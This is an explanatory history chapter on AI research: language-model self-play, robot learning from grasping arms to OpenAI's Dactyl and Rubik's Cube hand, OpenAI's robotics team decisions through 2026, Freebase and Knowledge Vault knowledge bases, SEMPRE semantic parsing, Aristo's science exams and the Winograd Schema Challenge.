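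Berner and colleagues expected their method to solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of the contest can run in parallel. That claim is plausible, but very little of the work people do fits this description. In drafting a contract, for example, the two parties are partly opponents, but a good contract leaves both better off. No program can simulate exactly how a court will read a clause ten years later. There is no final score, and lawyers may disagree about which draft was better. However long an agent practiced writing contracts against a copy of itself, it would not find out whether any of them would hold up.

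Researchers can build approximate simulators and train networks to act as judges, but agents trained by self-play then find the errors in them, as the box riders did. AlphaZero's game results were reliable because the rules were exact and the winner was clear. Self-play was still important because it showed that reinforcement learning could produce long-range planning at a large enough scale, and that a machine could go beyond human knowledge instead of only copying it. But it offered no way to apply those strengths to tasks that nobody could state as a game.

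In 2025 researchers returned to self-play, this time with language models as the players. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues had one model invent small programming problems and then solve them. For example, the model might have to work out what a program would print, and a computer ran the program to check the answer. The model received no reward for inventing a problem it always or never solved, and the most for one it solved only occasionally. This favored problems of suitable difficulty, much as self-play in games provides an opponent of suitable strength. The model improved at both programming and mathematics without any problems written by people.

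*SPIRAL*, by Liu and colleagues, returned to actual games by having a language model play noughts and crosses, a tiny form of poker and a trading game against itself, writing out its reasoning before each move. Training on the poker game alone raised its average score on mathematics tests by more than 8 percentage points. Hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, had barely transferred their skills to another task with the same boxes. The model in *SPIRAL* had already been trained on text about probability, mathematics and many games, so the poker probably strengthened habits of reasoning useful elsewhere, such as working through cases and weighing expected gains.

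## Robots as a path to general AI

Agents trained in games practice in worlds that people have programmed, and the hide-and-seek agents that learned to ride boxes showed how readily such agents exploit faults in the program. A robot practices on real objects, so it cannot exploit errors in simulated physics, though its designers could still write a bad reward. The real world also provides variety that nobody has to design, since every kitchen has different drawers. Robots also deal with the things that words stand for, as the grounding argument seemed to require. OpenAI listed a household robot among its goals in 2016.

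Robots were hard to train because they could not practice enough. OpenAI Five had 45,000 years of practice, but a robot arm gets only one hour of experience per hour, wears out, and may break whatever it hits while trying things at random. Google ran many arms at once to gather experience faster. OpenAI trained in simulators and then ran the trained system on a real robot, a method called simulation-to-reality transfer.

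### Grasping with 14 arms

Over two months, Google researchers used between 6 and 14 robot arms to record more than 800,000 attempts at picking up household and office objects from metal bins (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*). The team included Alex Krizhevsky, who had built AlexNet.

The arms used the same type of network as AlexNet. Given a camera picture and a proposed movement of the gripper, the network estimated the probability that making this movement and then closing the fingers would pick something up. A program used the network to score 64 possible movements, drew new ones similar to the best six, and repeated this for three rounds before sending the arm the best movement found. It did this two to five times a second, so the arm could adjust if an object rolled away.

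The system labeled each grasp attempt automatically. It counted an attempt as a success if the fingers stopped more than a centimeter apart, since that meant they were holding something. To detect thin objects, the arm also dropped whatever it held and compared pictures of the bin before and after the drop. People only changed the objects and switched the system on. The arms succeeded in 10 to 30 percent of attempts when they moved at random, and in about 70 percent by the end of the two months, when they mostly followed the network.

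The researchers then tested the system on objects it had never handled, removing each one after a successful grasp. Over the first 30 attempts it failed 17.5 percent of the time. A version that looked once and then moved without checking failed 33.7 percent of the time, and a hand-designed system with a depth camera failed 50.8 percent of the time.

More data helped. Networks failed 47.5 percent of the time when trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts, 36.7 percent with the first quarter and 25 percent with the first half. But the later attempts were also longer and more successful, so the amount of data may not explain the whole improvement.

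The arms learned to grip a sponge by pushing one finger into the middle, while they held hard objects from both sides. But Levine and colleagues did not expect the network to work on a very different robot, or to pick things off a shelf, because every training attempt had taken place on a flat surface. Up to 14 arms had worked for two months to learn one skill in one setting. Even if all 14 had run day and night, their combined experience would have been only about 2.3 years.

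### Simulators with the wrong colors

A simulator can supply far more experience than a physical robot can, but it is never quite accurate. It may leave out the slack in a robot's gears, the bending of its fingers, or some of the reflections in a scene. A network trained in a simulator may learn to depend on details that are wrong. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap.

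In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) varied their simulator in hundreds of thousands of unrealistic ways, rather than trying the obvious remedy of making it more accurate. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world might look like "just another variation".

The network had to find an object on a table from one camera image. The simulator changed the lights, the camera position and the number of irrelevant objects in every training image. It also covered the table, the floor and the robot with random colors, gradients and checks that did not resemble a real room. Because the simulator set each object's position, nobody had to label the images by hand.

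On real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimeters on average. Using these estimates and ordinary motion-planning software, a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables. Accuracy depended on the variety of the training images, and fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different surface patterns. When the training images contained no irrelevant objects, the average error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimeters.

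Tobin and colleagues had expected to need a network already trained on ImageNet's real photographs, but reported that this "proved to be false". Pre-training helped a lot when they had few simulated images, but with many images a network that started from random weights did nearly as well. In 2017 this was a reasonable argument for investing in simulators, though it holds only where a simulator can produce unlimited examples of the task. Wojciech Zaremba, who worked on this project and later led OpenAI's robotics team, eventually decided that the lack of pre-training had held robotics back.

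### Learning from a missed target

Sparse reward is a problem for robots too, since an arm that moves at random will hardly ever put a box where someone wants it. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from the failures. They compared it to a hockey player learning from a shot that misses to the right of the net, since the same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

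Suppose a gripper slides along a rail with marks from 0 to 5. Its goal is mark 5, but it makes three moves and stops at mark 3. The reward is −1 for each move that ends away from the goal and 0 for a move that ends on it. The program stores the attempt twice, once with the real goal and once as if the goal had been mark 3 all along:

| Move | Reward if the goal is 5 | Reward if the goal is 3 |
|---|---|---|
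| From 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| From 1 to 2 | −1 | −1 |
| From 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 |

With the goal at mark 5, every move looks equally bad, but with the goal relabeled as mark 3, the last move is a success, and the network learns that moving right from mark 2 is a good way to reach mark 3. The relabeling is valid because it doesn't change how the gripper moved. The network receives both the situation and the goal as inputs, so what it learns about marks 1 to 4 also helps with mark 5. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from stored experience, such as DQN.

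In a simple test, an agent had to turn one string of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. DQN alone could do this for strings of up to 13 digits. With relabeling, it could do this for strings of 50 digits, although there are about 10¹⁵ strings of that length.

The more important tests used a simulated arm, which had to push a box, lift a box to a point in the air, or hit a puck so that it slid to a spot out of the arm's reach. The basic learning method failed at all three tasks. With relabeling, it did all three almost perfectly, though half the training attempts in the lifting task started with the box already in the gripper. The best version took its substitute goals from places the object reached later in the same attempt.

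The researchers also tried rewarding the arm for bringing the object closer to the target. This failed on every task, with or without relabeling. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box, since a push in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved the lifting policy to a real robot, it worked in two of five attempts. After they retrained it with small random errors added to its position data, it worked in five of five. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) still teaches their method, hindsight experience replay, as an answer to sparse reward. But the method requires that whatever the agent ends up doing counts as reaching some useful goal. This is true of moving a box around a table. An agent that clicks at random on an airline's website can learn how to get back to the pages it happened to reach,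 but that does little to help it buy a ticket.

### Dactyl

OpenAI's most ambitious robot was the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. In 2018 OpenAI trained it to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system, which became known as Dactyl, worked.

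The researchers did all the training in simulation, and this time they varied the physics as well as the appearance. In each attempt the program multiplied the friction by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and the weights of the block and the hand's parts by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. It also slightly changed the size of the block and the direction of gravity, delayed some commands and gave the block small random pushes. These settings mostly stayed the same throughout an attempt, and the policy was an LSTM, so it could use the first few movements to adjust to a heavy block or a slow finger.

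OpenAI's reward at each step was the amount by which the block had turned towards the target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. It did not use hindsight relabeling here. OpenAI used the training program it had built for Dota 2, without changes, and this produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. At that rate, it took little more than an hour to match all the experience Google's arms could have gathered in two months.

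Without seeing any human examples, the hand learned several grips that people use. For precise work, it tended to use the little finger rather than the index finger, probably because this robot's little finger has an extra joint.

The hand also had touch sensors, but the researchers did not use them because the fingertip readings depended on things like air pressure, which they could not simulate well. Robots had appealed largely because they dealt with real physics, but a robot trained in a simulator could use only the senses that the simulator could imitate.

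On the real hand, Dactyl reached an average of 18.8 target orientations in a row (median 13), compared with an average of 43.4 in simulation. Each attempt ended when the hand failed or after 50 orientations. When OpenAI ran the same network again a year later, the average was 4. By then the team had modified the hand and its simulator, and the network had been tuned for the old versions.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

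The 2018 researchers had chosen the ranges of variation by hand, which took months of trial and error. For their next project, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this step and called the method automatic domain randomization:

1. Training starts in a single simulated world, with settings close to those measured on the real robot. Suppose the cube is exactly 5.7 centimeters wide.
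2. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy does there.
3. If the average result is above an upper threshold, the program moves that edge outwards, perhaps to 5.8 centimeters. If it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves back.
4. The policy keeps training in worlds drawn from the current ranges, which widen as it improves.

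By the end of training, the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimeters, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth. On the old block task, a network trained for two weeks with automatically set ranges averaged 13.3 targets on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for one trained for the same time with hand-picked ranges. A network trained much longer with the automatic method averaged 32.

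A Rubik's Cube is much harder to handle than a block because its faces jam if they are slightly out of line. OpenAI trained the policy for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, giving it a total of about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

For the test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it but easier to set up. The full sequence took 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, or 43 moves. Half of it took 22 moves, including 15 quarter turns. Each system had ten attempts:

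| Training | How it sensed the faces | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
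| Automatic ranges, longest training | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result for the full scramble was two successes in ten, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The test was severe, since almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns. But this result depended on a special cube with built-in sensors that tracked the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, even on a cube with specially cut stickers, the hand never completed the full sequence.

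The hand kept working, at least for several moves, when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which had occurred in training. The researchers did not count how often it succeeded under these conditions, but they measured how it adapted in simulation. After practice, it flipped the cube in about 4 seconds, some 1.6 seconds faster than on its first flip, and it slowed down again if they erased the LSTM's memory. The network's weights did not change, so it was adjusting to the particular cube and hand through its memory alone.

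Critics pointed out that a conventional program, the Kociemba solver, chose the moves to solve the cube, and the network only carried them out. Akkaya and colleagues said so in the paper, although its title suggests otherwise. In a comment below *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021), C. L. Nehaniv complained that the approach produced "just the motor actions". This is a fair correction to the headline but a weak objection to the research, because computers could already find the moves, while no robot hand of this kind could yet perform them.

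Another comment, signed by Oliver Brock, raised a stronger objection by linking to videos of a robot doing similar things with objects in its hand "without learning, without data". OpenAI could answer that its method was meant to carry over to other tasks, and the step from block to cube supports this. But each task still had its own network, and somebody had to build a detailed model of the cube before the hand could practice, while a household contains thousands of objects.

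### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, a few months after it introduced GPT-3, a very large language model. The decision became public in the summer of 2021, when Zaremba told Weights & Biases that he had disbanded the team. He said they had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that the robots generated themselves. He now believed that pre-training gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" and that other techniques could be applied afterward. GPT-3 had learned to do many tasks by predicting the next word in text, and robotics had no comparable data.

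The figure of 100 was not meant literally, since nobody had measured IQ points per dollar. But the comparison makes sense, because the robot hand could handle a cube after 13,000 years of practice, while GPT-3 could attempt a huge range of tasks after reading text that people had already written.

Zaremba also said that he still believed "quite strongly" in the robotics team's approach, and that a robotics company would probably have continued with it. OpenAI closed the team because its goal was general AI and, as it told VentureBeat, other approaches such as reinforcement learning with human feedback were bringing faster progress. Robots are also expensive, which may have contributed to the decision.

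His advice for a robotics company was quite different from OpenAI's approach. He would have looked for a market where the movements were not too complicated, hired many people, recorded a million movements and trained on them with supervised learning. He thought researchers were too excited about reinforcement learning and neglected this simpler method. He said powerful video models might also help with robots, as text models had with language, but they needed far more computation and might be too slow to control a robot in real time.

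### Robots with pre-trained models

Other laboratories continued with simulated hands. *DeXtreme* (2022) repeated the block task on a different robot hand, without the cage of cameras that had surrounded OpenAI's. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), reinforcement learning in simulation is still the "workhorse" for turning objects in the hand, because such movements are hard for people to demonstrate to a robot.

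Language models now do some of the design work. The same survey describes Eureka, which uses a language model to write and improve the reward function. Its reward functions outperformed those written by human experts in 83 percent of 29 simulated environments, and researchers used one to train a simulated Shadow Hand to spin a pen. A successor to Eureka also chooses the ranges for randomization, about as well as people do.

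For many other tasks, developers now take a model pre-trained on text and pictures and train it further on recordings of robots, so that it outputs movements as well as words. Because the model can already recognize a mug and follow an instruction, the scarce robot data only has to teach it how to move. This partly supplies the pre-training that Zaremba found lacking. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models work this way, and a second generation in 2026 extended them to controlling a robot's whole body.

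OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024 with a new team and a partnership with Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own models. That month OpenAI started building a laboratory in San Francisco to collect robot data, and by early 2026 it had about 100 data collectors working in three shifts (凤凰网, *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！*, 2026). This was close to what Zaremba had recommended, and OpenAI was also pursuing his other idea, video models. Greg Brockman said in 2026 that OpenAI would continue research on Sora, its video generator, for the sake of robotics, which was "still a little bit in the research phase" (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

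In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved its robotics team for the second time. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the researchers joined the company's main research group and the hardware staff moved to its applied division. OpenAI said it was trying to speed up its work on robots. At the start of the year it had expected to build on Sora, but it had since found that its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. It was also under pressure to cut costs. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the decision to mean that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

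The best evidence for this view comes from a test by the chip company Nvidia. An agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8 percent of the time on simulated handling tasks, compared with 51 percent for specialized robot models. The agent used OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Without it, the score was 66.3 percent, still well above the specialized models, according to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*.

These tasks were simulated, however, and the reality gap applies to GPT-6 as it did to Dactyl. On a puzzle that required precise contact and control of force, GPT-6 succeeded 10 percent of the time, as 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) notes. OpenAI's hand had practiced fine control of contact for thousands of simulated years, and text contains little information about that skill. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) summarizes a related point by Russ Tedrake of MIT, that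 companies with robots in factories collect data about those sites that general data sets can't replace.

OpenAI is still building its own humanoid robot. According to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, considers the robot's "brain" harder to make than its body and hopes to show the robot in public in 2027.

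## Knowledge bases and semantic parsing

Other researchers worked on language without games or robots. In their view, a machine understands a question when it can translate the question into a precise query (semantic parsing), run the query on a knowledge base, and reason from what it finds. Richardson (2018) compares this classical approach to a compiler, which turns code into instructions a processor can run. Researchers also call a knowledge base a knowledge graph when they think of it as a network of linked things.

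### Facts as triples

Most knowledge bases store a fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object:

(Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu)

Freebase, the largest public knowledge base of the time, used codes in place of names, so Obama was /m/02mjmr. The codes distinguished people with the same name. They also made a fact independent of its wording, so "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Honolulu is Obama's birthplace" both became the same triple. The schema, or ontology, listed the relations and types of thing the knowledge base could contain.

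A program can combine triples to answer questions that nobody has answered in writing. To count the dramas starring Tom Cruise, it finds everything with the genre "drama", finds everything in which Cruise acted, and counts the items in both sets.

### Gathering the facts

The oldest large project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His staff spent decades writing common-sense facts and rules by hand in formal logic. Freebase, which opened in 2007, combined existing databases with contributions from volunteers. Google bought the company behind it in 2010, and in 2012 launched its own Knowledge Graph, which supplies the panels of facts beside search results. At Carnegie Mellon University, the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) had been extracting facts from web pages since 2010. It used the facts it had collected to find new ways of phrasing them, then searched for those phrasings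 to find more facts.

Google tried machine reading on a much larger scale with a research project that Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) described in *Knowledge Vault*. They compared its size with that of other knowledge bases:

| Knowledge base | Main source | Things | Kinds of relation | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL | Machine reading | 5.2 million | 306 | 435,000 |
| Freebase | People and existing databases | 40 million | 35,000 | 637 million |
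| Knowledge Graph | People and existing databases | 570 million | 35,000 | 18 billion |
| Knowledge Vault | Machine reading | 45 million | 4,469 | 271 million |

For NELL and Knowledge Vault, the last column counts only facts with an estimated probability of at least 0.9.

Google wanted machine reading because even Freebase had large gaps. It lacked a place of birth for 71 percent of the people it listed and a nationality for 75 percent. Volunteers mostly added well-known facts about well-known people, and Wikipedia had almost stopped growing.

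Knowledge Vault used facts already in Freebase to train a program to extract facts from text. To find marriages, the program took known couples such as Barack and Michelle Obama, found sentences that mentioned both partners, and learned which word patterns tended to connect their names. It then looked for the same patterns around other pairs of names. Separate programs looked for facts in the layout of web pages, in tables, and in labels that website owners had added for search engines.

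Many of the extracted facts were wrong, so Knowledge Vault also used Freebase to estimate how plausible each one was. Suppose a web page stated that Obama was born in Kenya, and Freebase had no birthplace for him. Freebase recorded that he had been president of the United States, which made the claim unlikely. Knowledge Vault combined this estimate with the evidence from the web into one probability.

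The system produced 1.6 billion candidate facts. Of these, 324 million had a probability of at least 0.7, and 271 million had at least 0.9. About a third of the facts in the top group were not in Freebase. The probabilities were realistic, since about 90 percent of the facts rated 0.9 turned out to be true. But Dong and colleagues mostly judged truth by an automatic rule, which counted a fact as false if Freebase listed only other values for the same relation. On a smaller sample that people checked, the system ranked a true fact above a false one 87 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent under the automatic rule.

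Ordinary sentences were a poor source of facts. They supplied 330 million candidates, but only 7.1 million reached a probability of 0.9 on the evidence of the text alone, compared with 94 million from the layout of web pages. Most of what the project extracted with confidence therefore came from pages that were already organized a little like a database. Even a probability of 0.9 was too low for Google's search engine, whose Knowledge Graph required 99 percent accuracy, as Dong (2014) noted in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, a talk given the same year.

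Triples also worked poorly for some kinds of knowledge. Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and Larry Page held the post in 2014, so a triple naming the company's chief executive needs dates. Dong and colleagues doubted that triples could express the difference between running and jogging, or between jazz and blues. They also expected common sense to be hard to extract from text, because people rarely write down what everyone knows.

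### From a question to a query

A knowledge base is of little use to most people unless they can ask it questions in ordinary language. Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, presented a program called SEMPRE that could do the translation for any topic in Freebase. It handles "Where was Obama born?" as follows:

1. It looks up words and phrases in a lexicon. "Obama" can stand for Barack Obama, and "born" for the relation PeopleBornHere, which links a place to the people born there. One of 17 handwritten rules turns "where" into the type Location. The program may skip words, and here it skips "was".
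2. It combines the pieces. Joining PeopleBornHere with Barack Obama gives the set of things that have him on their list of people born there. Intersecting this set with all locations gives a complete query, which researchers call a logical form: Type.Location ⊓ PeopleBornHere.BarackObama.
3. It builds other logical forms in the same way, because most words have several possible meanings. It keeps up to 200 candidates for each part of the question.
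4. It gives each candidate a score and turns the scores into probabilities.
5. It translates the most probable candidate into a standard database language, runs it on Freebase, and returns the result, Honolulu.

The score adds up many small pieces of evidence, called features, each multiplied by a weight that the program has learned. One feature measures how many pairs of things a phrase and a relation have in common. "Born in" often connects the same people and places as the place-of-birth relation in Freebase, though in the noisy web data it also matched the end date of a marriage four times. Another feature records whether the query returns anything, since people usually ask questions that have an answer. The probability of a candidate d is:

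p(d) = exp(score of d) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates

Suppose there were only three candidates, with these scores:

| Candidate meaning | Result | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where Barack Obama was born | Honolulu | 2 | 0.67 |
| Places where Barack Obama has lived | Several cities | 1 | 0.24 |
| Places where the Japanese city of Obama was born | Nothing | 0 | 0.09 |

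The relation being asked about is barely indicated in some questions. In "Which college did Obama go to?", the verb "go" could mean many things. SEMPRE therefore searches Freebase for relations that can connect a university with a person, and finds the Education relation. Berant and colleagues call this step bridging.

### Learning from answers alone

Earlier semantic parsers learned from questions that experts had paired with the correct logical form. This labeling was slow and expensive, so the data sets were small and usually covered one subject, such as US geography. SEMPRE needed only questions paired with answers. During training it ran its candidate queries, checked which returned the right answer, and adjusted the weights to raise the total probability of those candidates, which is 0.67 in the example above. One pass through the training questions took about 600,000 queries.

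Answers give a parser less information to learn from than logical forms do, because a wrong logical form can return the right answer. If Freebase listed only Honolulu among the places where Obama had lived, a query for those places would correctly answer a question about his birthplace, and training would reward it. SEMPRE, which learned only from questions and their answers, still got 62 percent right on an existing set of 917 questions, compared with 59 percent for the best earlier system, which had learned from full logical forms.

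Learning from answers also let people with no training in logic supply the data. Berant and colleagues started with "Where was Barack Obama born?" and used Google's search suggestions to find similar questions, then repeated the process with the new questions until they had a million. They sent 100,000 of them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, at three cents a question. The workers had to find each answer on the Freebase page about the person or thing in the question. The resulting set, WebQuestions, has 5,810 questions and became a standard test.

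On WebQuestions, SEMPRE's accuracy was 31.4 percent, with partial credit for incomplete lists. A version without the new methods scored 26.9 percent. These were questions that people really typed into Google, and the program got more than two thirds of them wrong, for several reasons:

- Ambiguity. In "What kind of system of government does the United States have?", the name "United States" matched 231 things in Freebase and the verb "have" matched 203 relations, which makes almost 47,000 pairs before the program even considers the other words.
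- Grammar. Asked where Walt Disney lived before he died, SEMPRE returned the place where he died.
- Missing facts. The full answer to a question about Taylor Lautner's films has 17 titles, but his Freebase page listed only 10 of them, and the workers could choose only from that page.
- Wording that matches no relation. Freebase had no relation for "daughter", as Kwiatkowski, Choi and colleagues pointed out in another 2013 paper. A parser had to work out that a daughter is a child whose gender is female.
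- Questions outside the schema. The workers' answer to what James Madison was most famous for was "President of the United States", because Freebase had no entry for writing the Bill of Rights that they could choose.

Better parsers could fix the first two problems, but the rest came from the knowledge base. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) reports that researchers who later wrote logical forms for WebQuestions found 18.5 percent of the questions "not answerable". This was after Berant and colleagues had let workers mark questions as unanswerable and had kept only the 6,642 or so for which at least two workers gave the same answer. Freebase could probably answer a much smaller share of the questions people ask in general.

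### The funders and their reasons

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded much of this work. Its Machine Reading program, which was running by 2011, aimed to turn text into knowledge that reasoning programs could use. In 2012 it announced DEFT, or Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text, which supported SEMPRE. DARPA wanted programs that could "see through language to meaning in text". According to its *DEFT* page, intelligence analysts had more to read than they could manage, and much of what they needed was only implied. DARPA also wanted the program to automate the first stages of writing reports. It planned to run DEFT for four and a half years, according to *DARPA launches DEFT program to pull actionable intelligence out of ambiguously worded text* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2012).

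Big Mechanism, which DARPA launched in 2014, was more ambitious. Woodie (2014) reported that the agency would give $45 million to 12 groups over several years. The program's manager, Paul Cohen, argued that knowledge of complicated systems is scattered across a literature so large and contradictory that no one can fully understand such a system. The program started with the molecular signals that make cells cancerous. SRI International, a contractor, describes three tasks: turning papers into structured statements, assembling these into a working model of the cell, and using the model to explain things to people. DARPA wanted to tie every part of a model to the data for and against it, according to Defense One's *Big data really needs a 'big mechanism,' DARPA says* (2014).

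Paul Allen, a private funder, had similar hopes. He wanted a "Digital Aristotle", an "easy-to-use, all-encompassing knowledge storehouse" that would advance AI, and had supported work on it for about a decade before founding the Allen Institute for AI. In 2014 the institute started Project Aristo, whose first goal was to answer school science questions reliably.

For an analyst or a cancer researcher, a knowledge base had advantages over any language model of the time. Anyone could read the query behind an answer and check whether the program had interpreted the question correctly. Each fact could carry a link to its source. When Larry Page replaced Eric Schmidt as Google's chief executive, one change to the database corrected every answer that depended on it. A neural network stores what it has learned across millions of weights, and nobody knew which ones to change. The recurrent networks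 of 2013 were hardly an alternative, because they could not keep to a subject for more than a few phrases. But the funders underestimated how much knowledge a program would need before the advantages of a knowledge base mattered.

### School science exams

The Allen Institute's exams included a multiple-choice question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. The correct choice is that they move faster. To reach that answer by reasoning over stored facts, a program has to combine the fact that melting involves heating with the fact that particles move faster at higher temperatures.

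In 2016 the Allen Institute for AI ran a public contest using science questions for American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues hoped it would draw researchers to a problem that seemed to require reasoning and common sense (*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, 2016). 780 teams took part, and the best program scored 59.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four options. A Japanese project to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam ended the same year, partly because it was hard to make a machine grasp meaning.

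Three years later, Aristo scored 91.6 percent on New York State's eighth-grade science exam and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system combined eight solvers. One worked much as the founders had imagined, by linking the question to each possible answer through a network of triples. But most of the score came from two solvers built on BERT and RoBERTa, large language models that had learned by filling in missing words. The team trained these models further on reading-comprehension and science questions. For each exam question, they then retrieved related sentences, gave them to the model together with one answer at a time, and chose the answer with the highest score.

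The result covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam, and the 91.6 percent score represents 109 correct answers out of 119. Other tests support it within those limits. Aristo scored 93.3 percent on exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began. A version given only the answers, without the questions, got 38 percent over all the science questions, so clues in the wording of the answers explain little of the success. When Clark and colleagues changed "lowering" bus fares to "raising" them in a question about saving energy, and "decreasing" the cost of gasoline to "increasing" it, Aristo correctly switched its answer.

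Aristo also made mistakes that few pupils would make. It retrieved several sentences stating that the Moon goes around the Earth in about 27.3 days, but then chose 365 days over 30 as its answer. On a simple test of counting objects it scored 6 percent, worse than guessing. Clark and colleagues concluded that Aristo did reason in some way, but not by manipulating symbols, the method most AI researchers had long expected a reasoning program to use.

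### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a specialist in knowledge and logic, proposed a test meant to be hard to pass without common sense. In its best-known question, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and must say which object "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

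Each test question used one sentence from a pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time. Levesque also excluded pairs that word statistics could solve. For example, he ruled out a sentence in which either a racecar or a school bus could be the thing going "so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

The first Winograd Schema Challenge took place in 2016, with a $25,000 prize for any program that scored at least 90 percent in each of two rounds. Six programs from four teams entered, and none got past the first round, which consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published texts. In *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz list a best score of 48 percent, or 58 percent after they corrected punctuation in the input that had caused errors in one team's programs. *Human tests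 of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that people agreed with the intended answers 91 percent of the time on the larger collection the questions came from.

Most of the other entries used stored knowledge, but their designers had included only what the published examples required, so the programs did no better than chance on new examples. The results were a realistic indication of what a small team could build, since every new sentence might depend on another fact about suitcases, potatoes or college fees. They were not a fair test of a knowledge base as large as Cyc.

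Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used no stored facts. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the sentence to which a language model gave the higher probability. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.04 after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too" and 0.02 after the version ending in "the suitcase is too". The method then picks the trophy. If the probabilities for "small" are 0.01 and 0.03, it picks the suitcase when the original sentence ends in "small". Speech recognizers had used language models in the same way for years to choose among candidate transcripts.

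With 14 recurrent networks voting together, Trinh and Le reached 63.7 percent on 273 Winograd questions. The previous best was 52.8 percent, from a neural network with a knowledge base. They had selected some of the training text for its similarity to the questions, though without using the answers. Scores then rose quickly:

| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | Neural network with a knowledge base | 52.8% |
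| June 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, with no training for the task | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | A pre-trained model with further training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A larger model trained on many similar questions | 90.1% |

Critics doubted that this was common sense. *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018) replied to Trinh and Le that data-driven methods could not be serious models of the reasoning that language requires. *Back to Square One* (2021) scored models more strictly and removed clues that gave away the answer, after which every model it tested performed at chance. Other researchers had already shown that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 questions, despite Levesque's rule. For instance, "repair" goes with roofs much more often than with trees.

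The test's creators came to agree that it was flawed. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, wrote that solving it does not show an ability to reason with common sense. They recalled several early warnings, including one from Ed Hovy, who told Leora Morgenstern at a 2011 meeting of DARPA's Machine Reading program that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when his system scored 72.5 percent.

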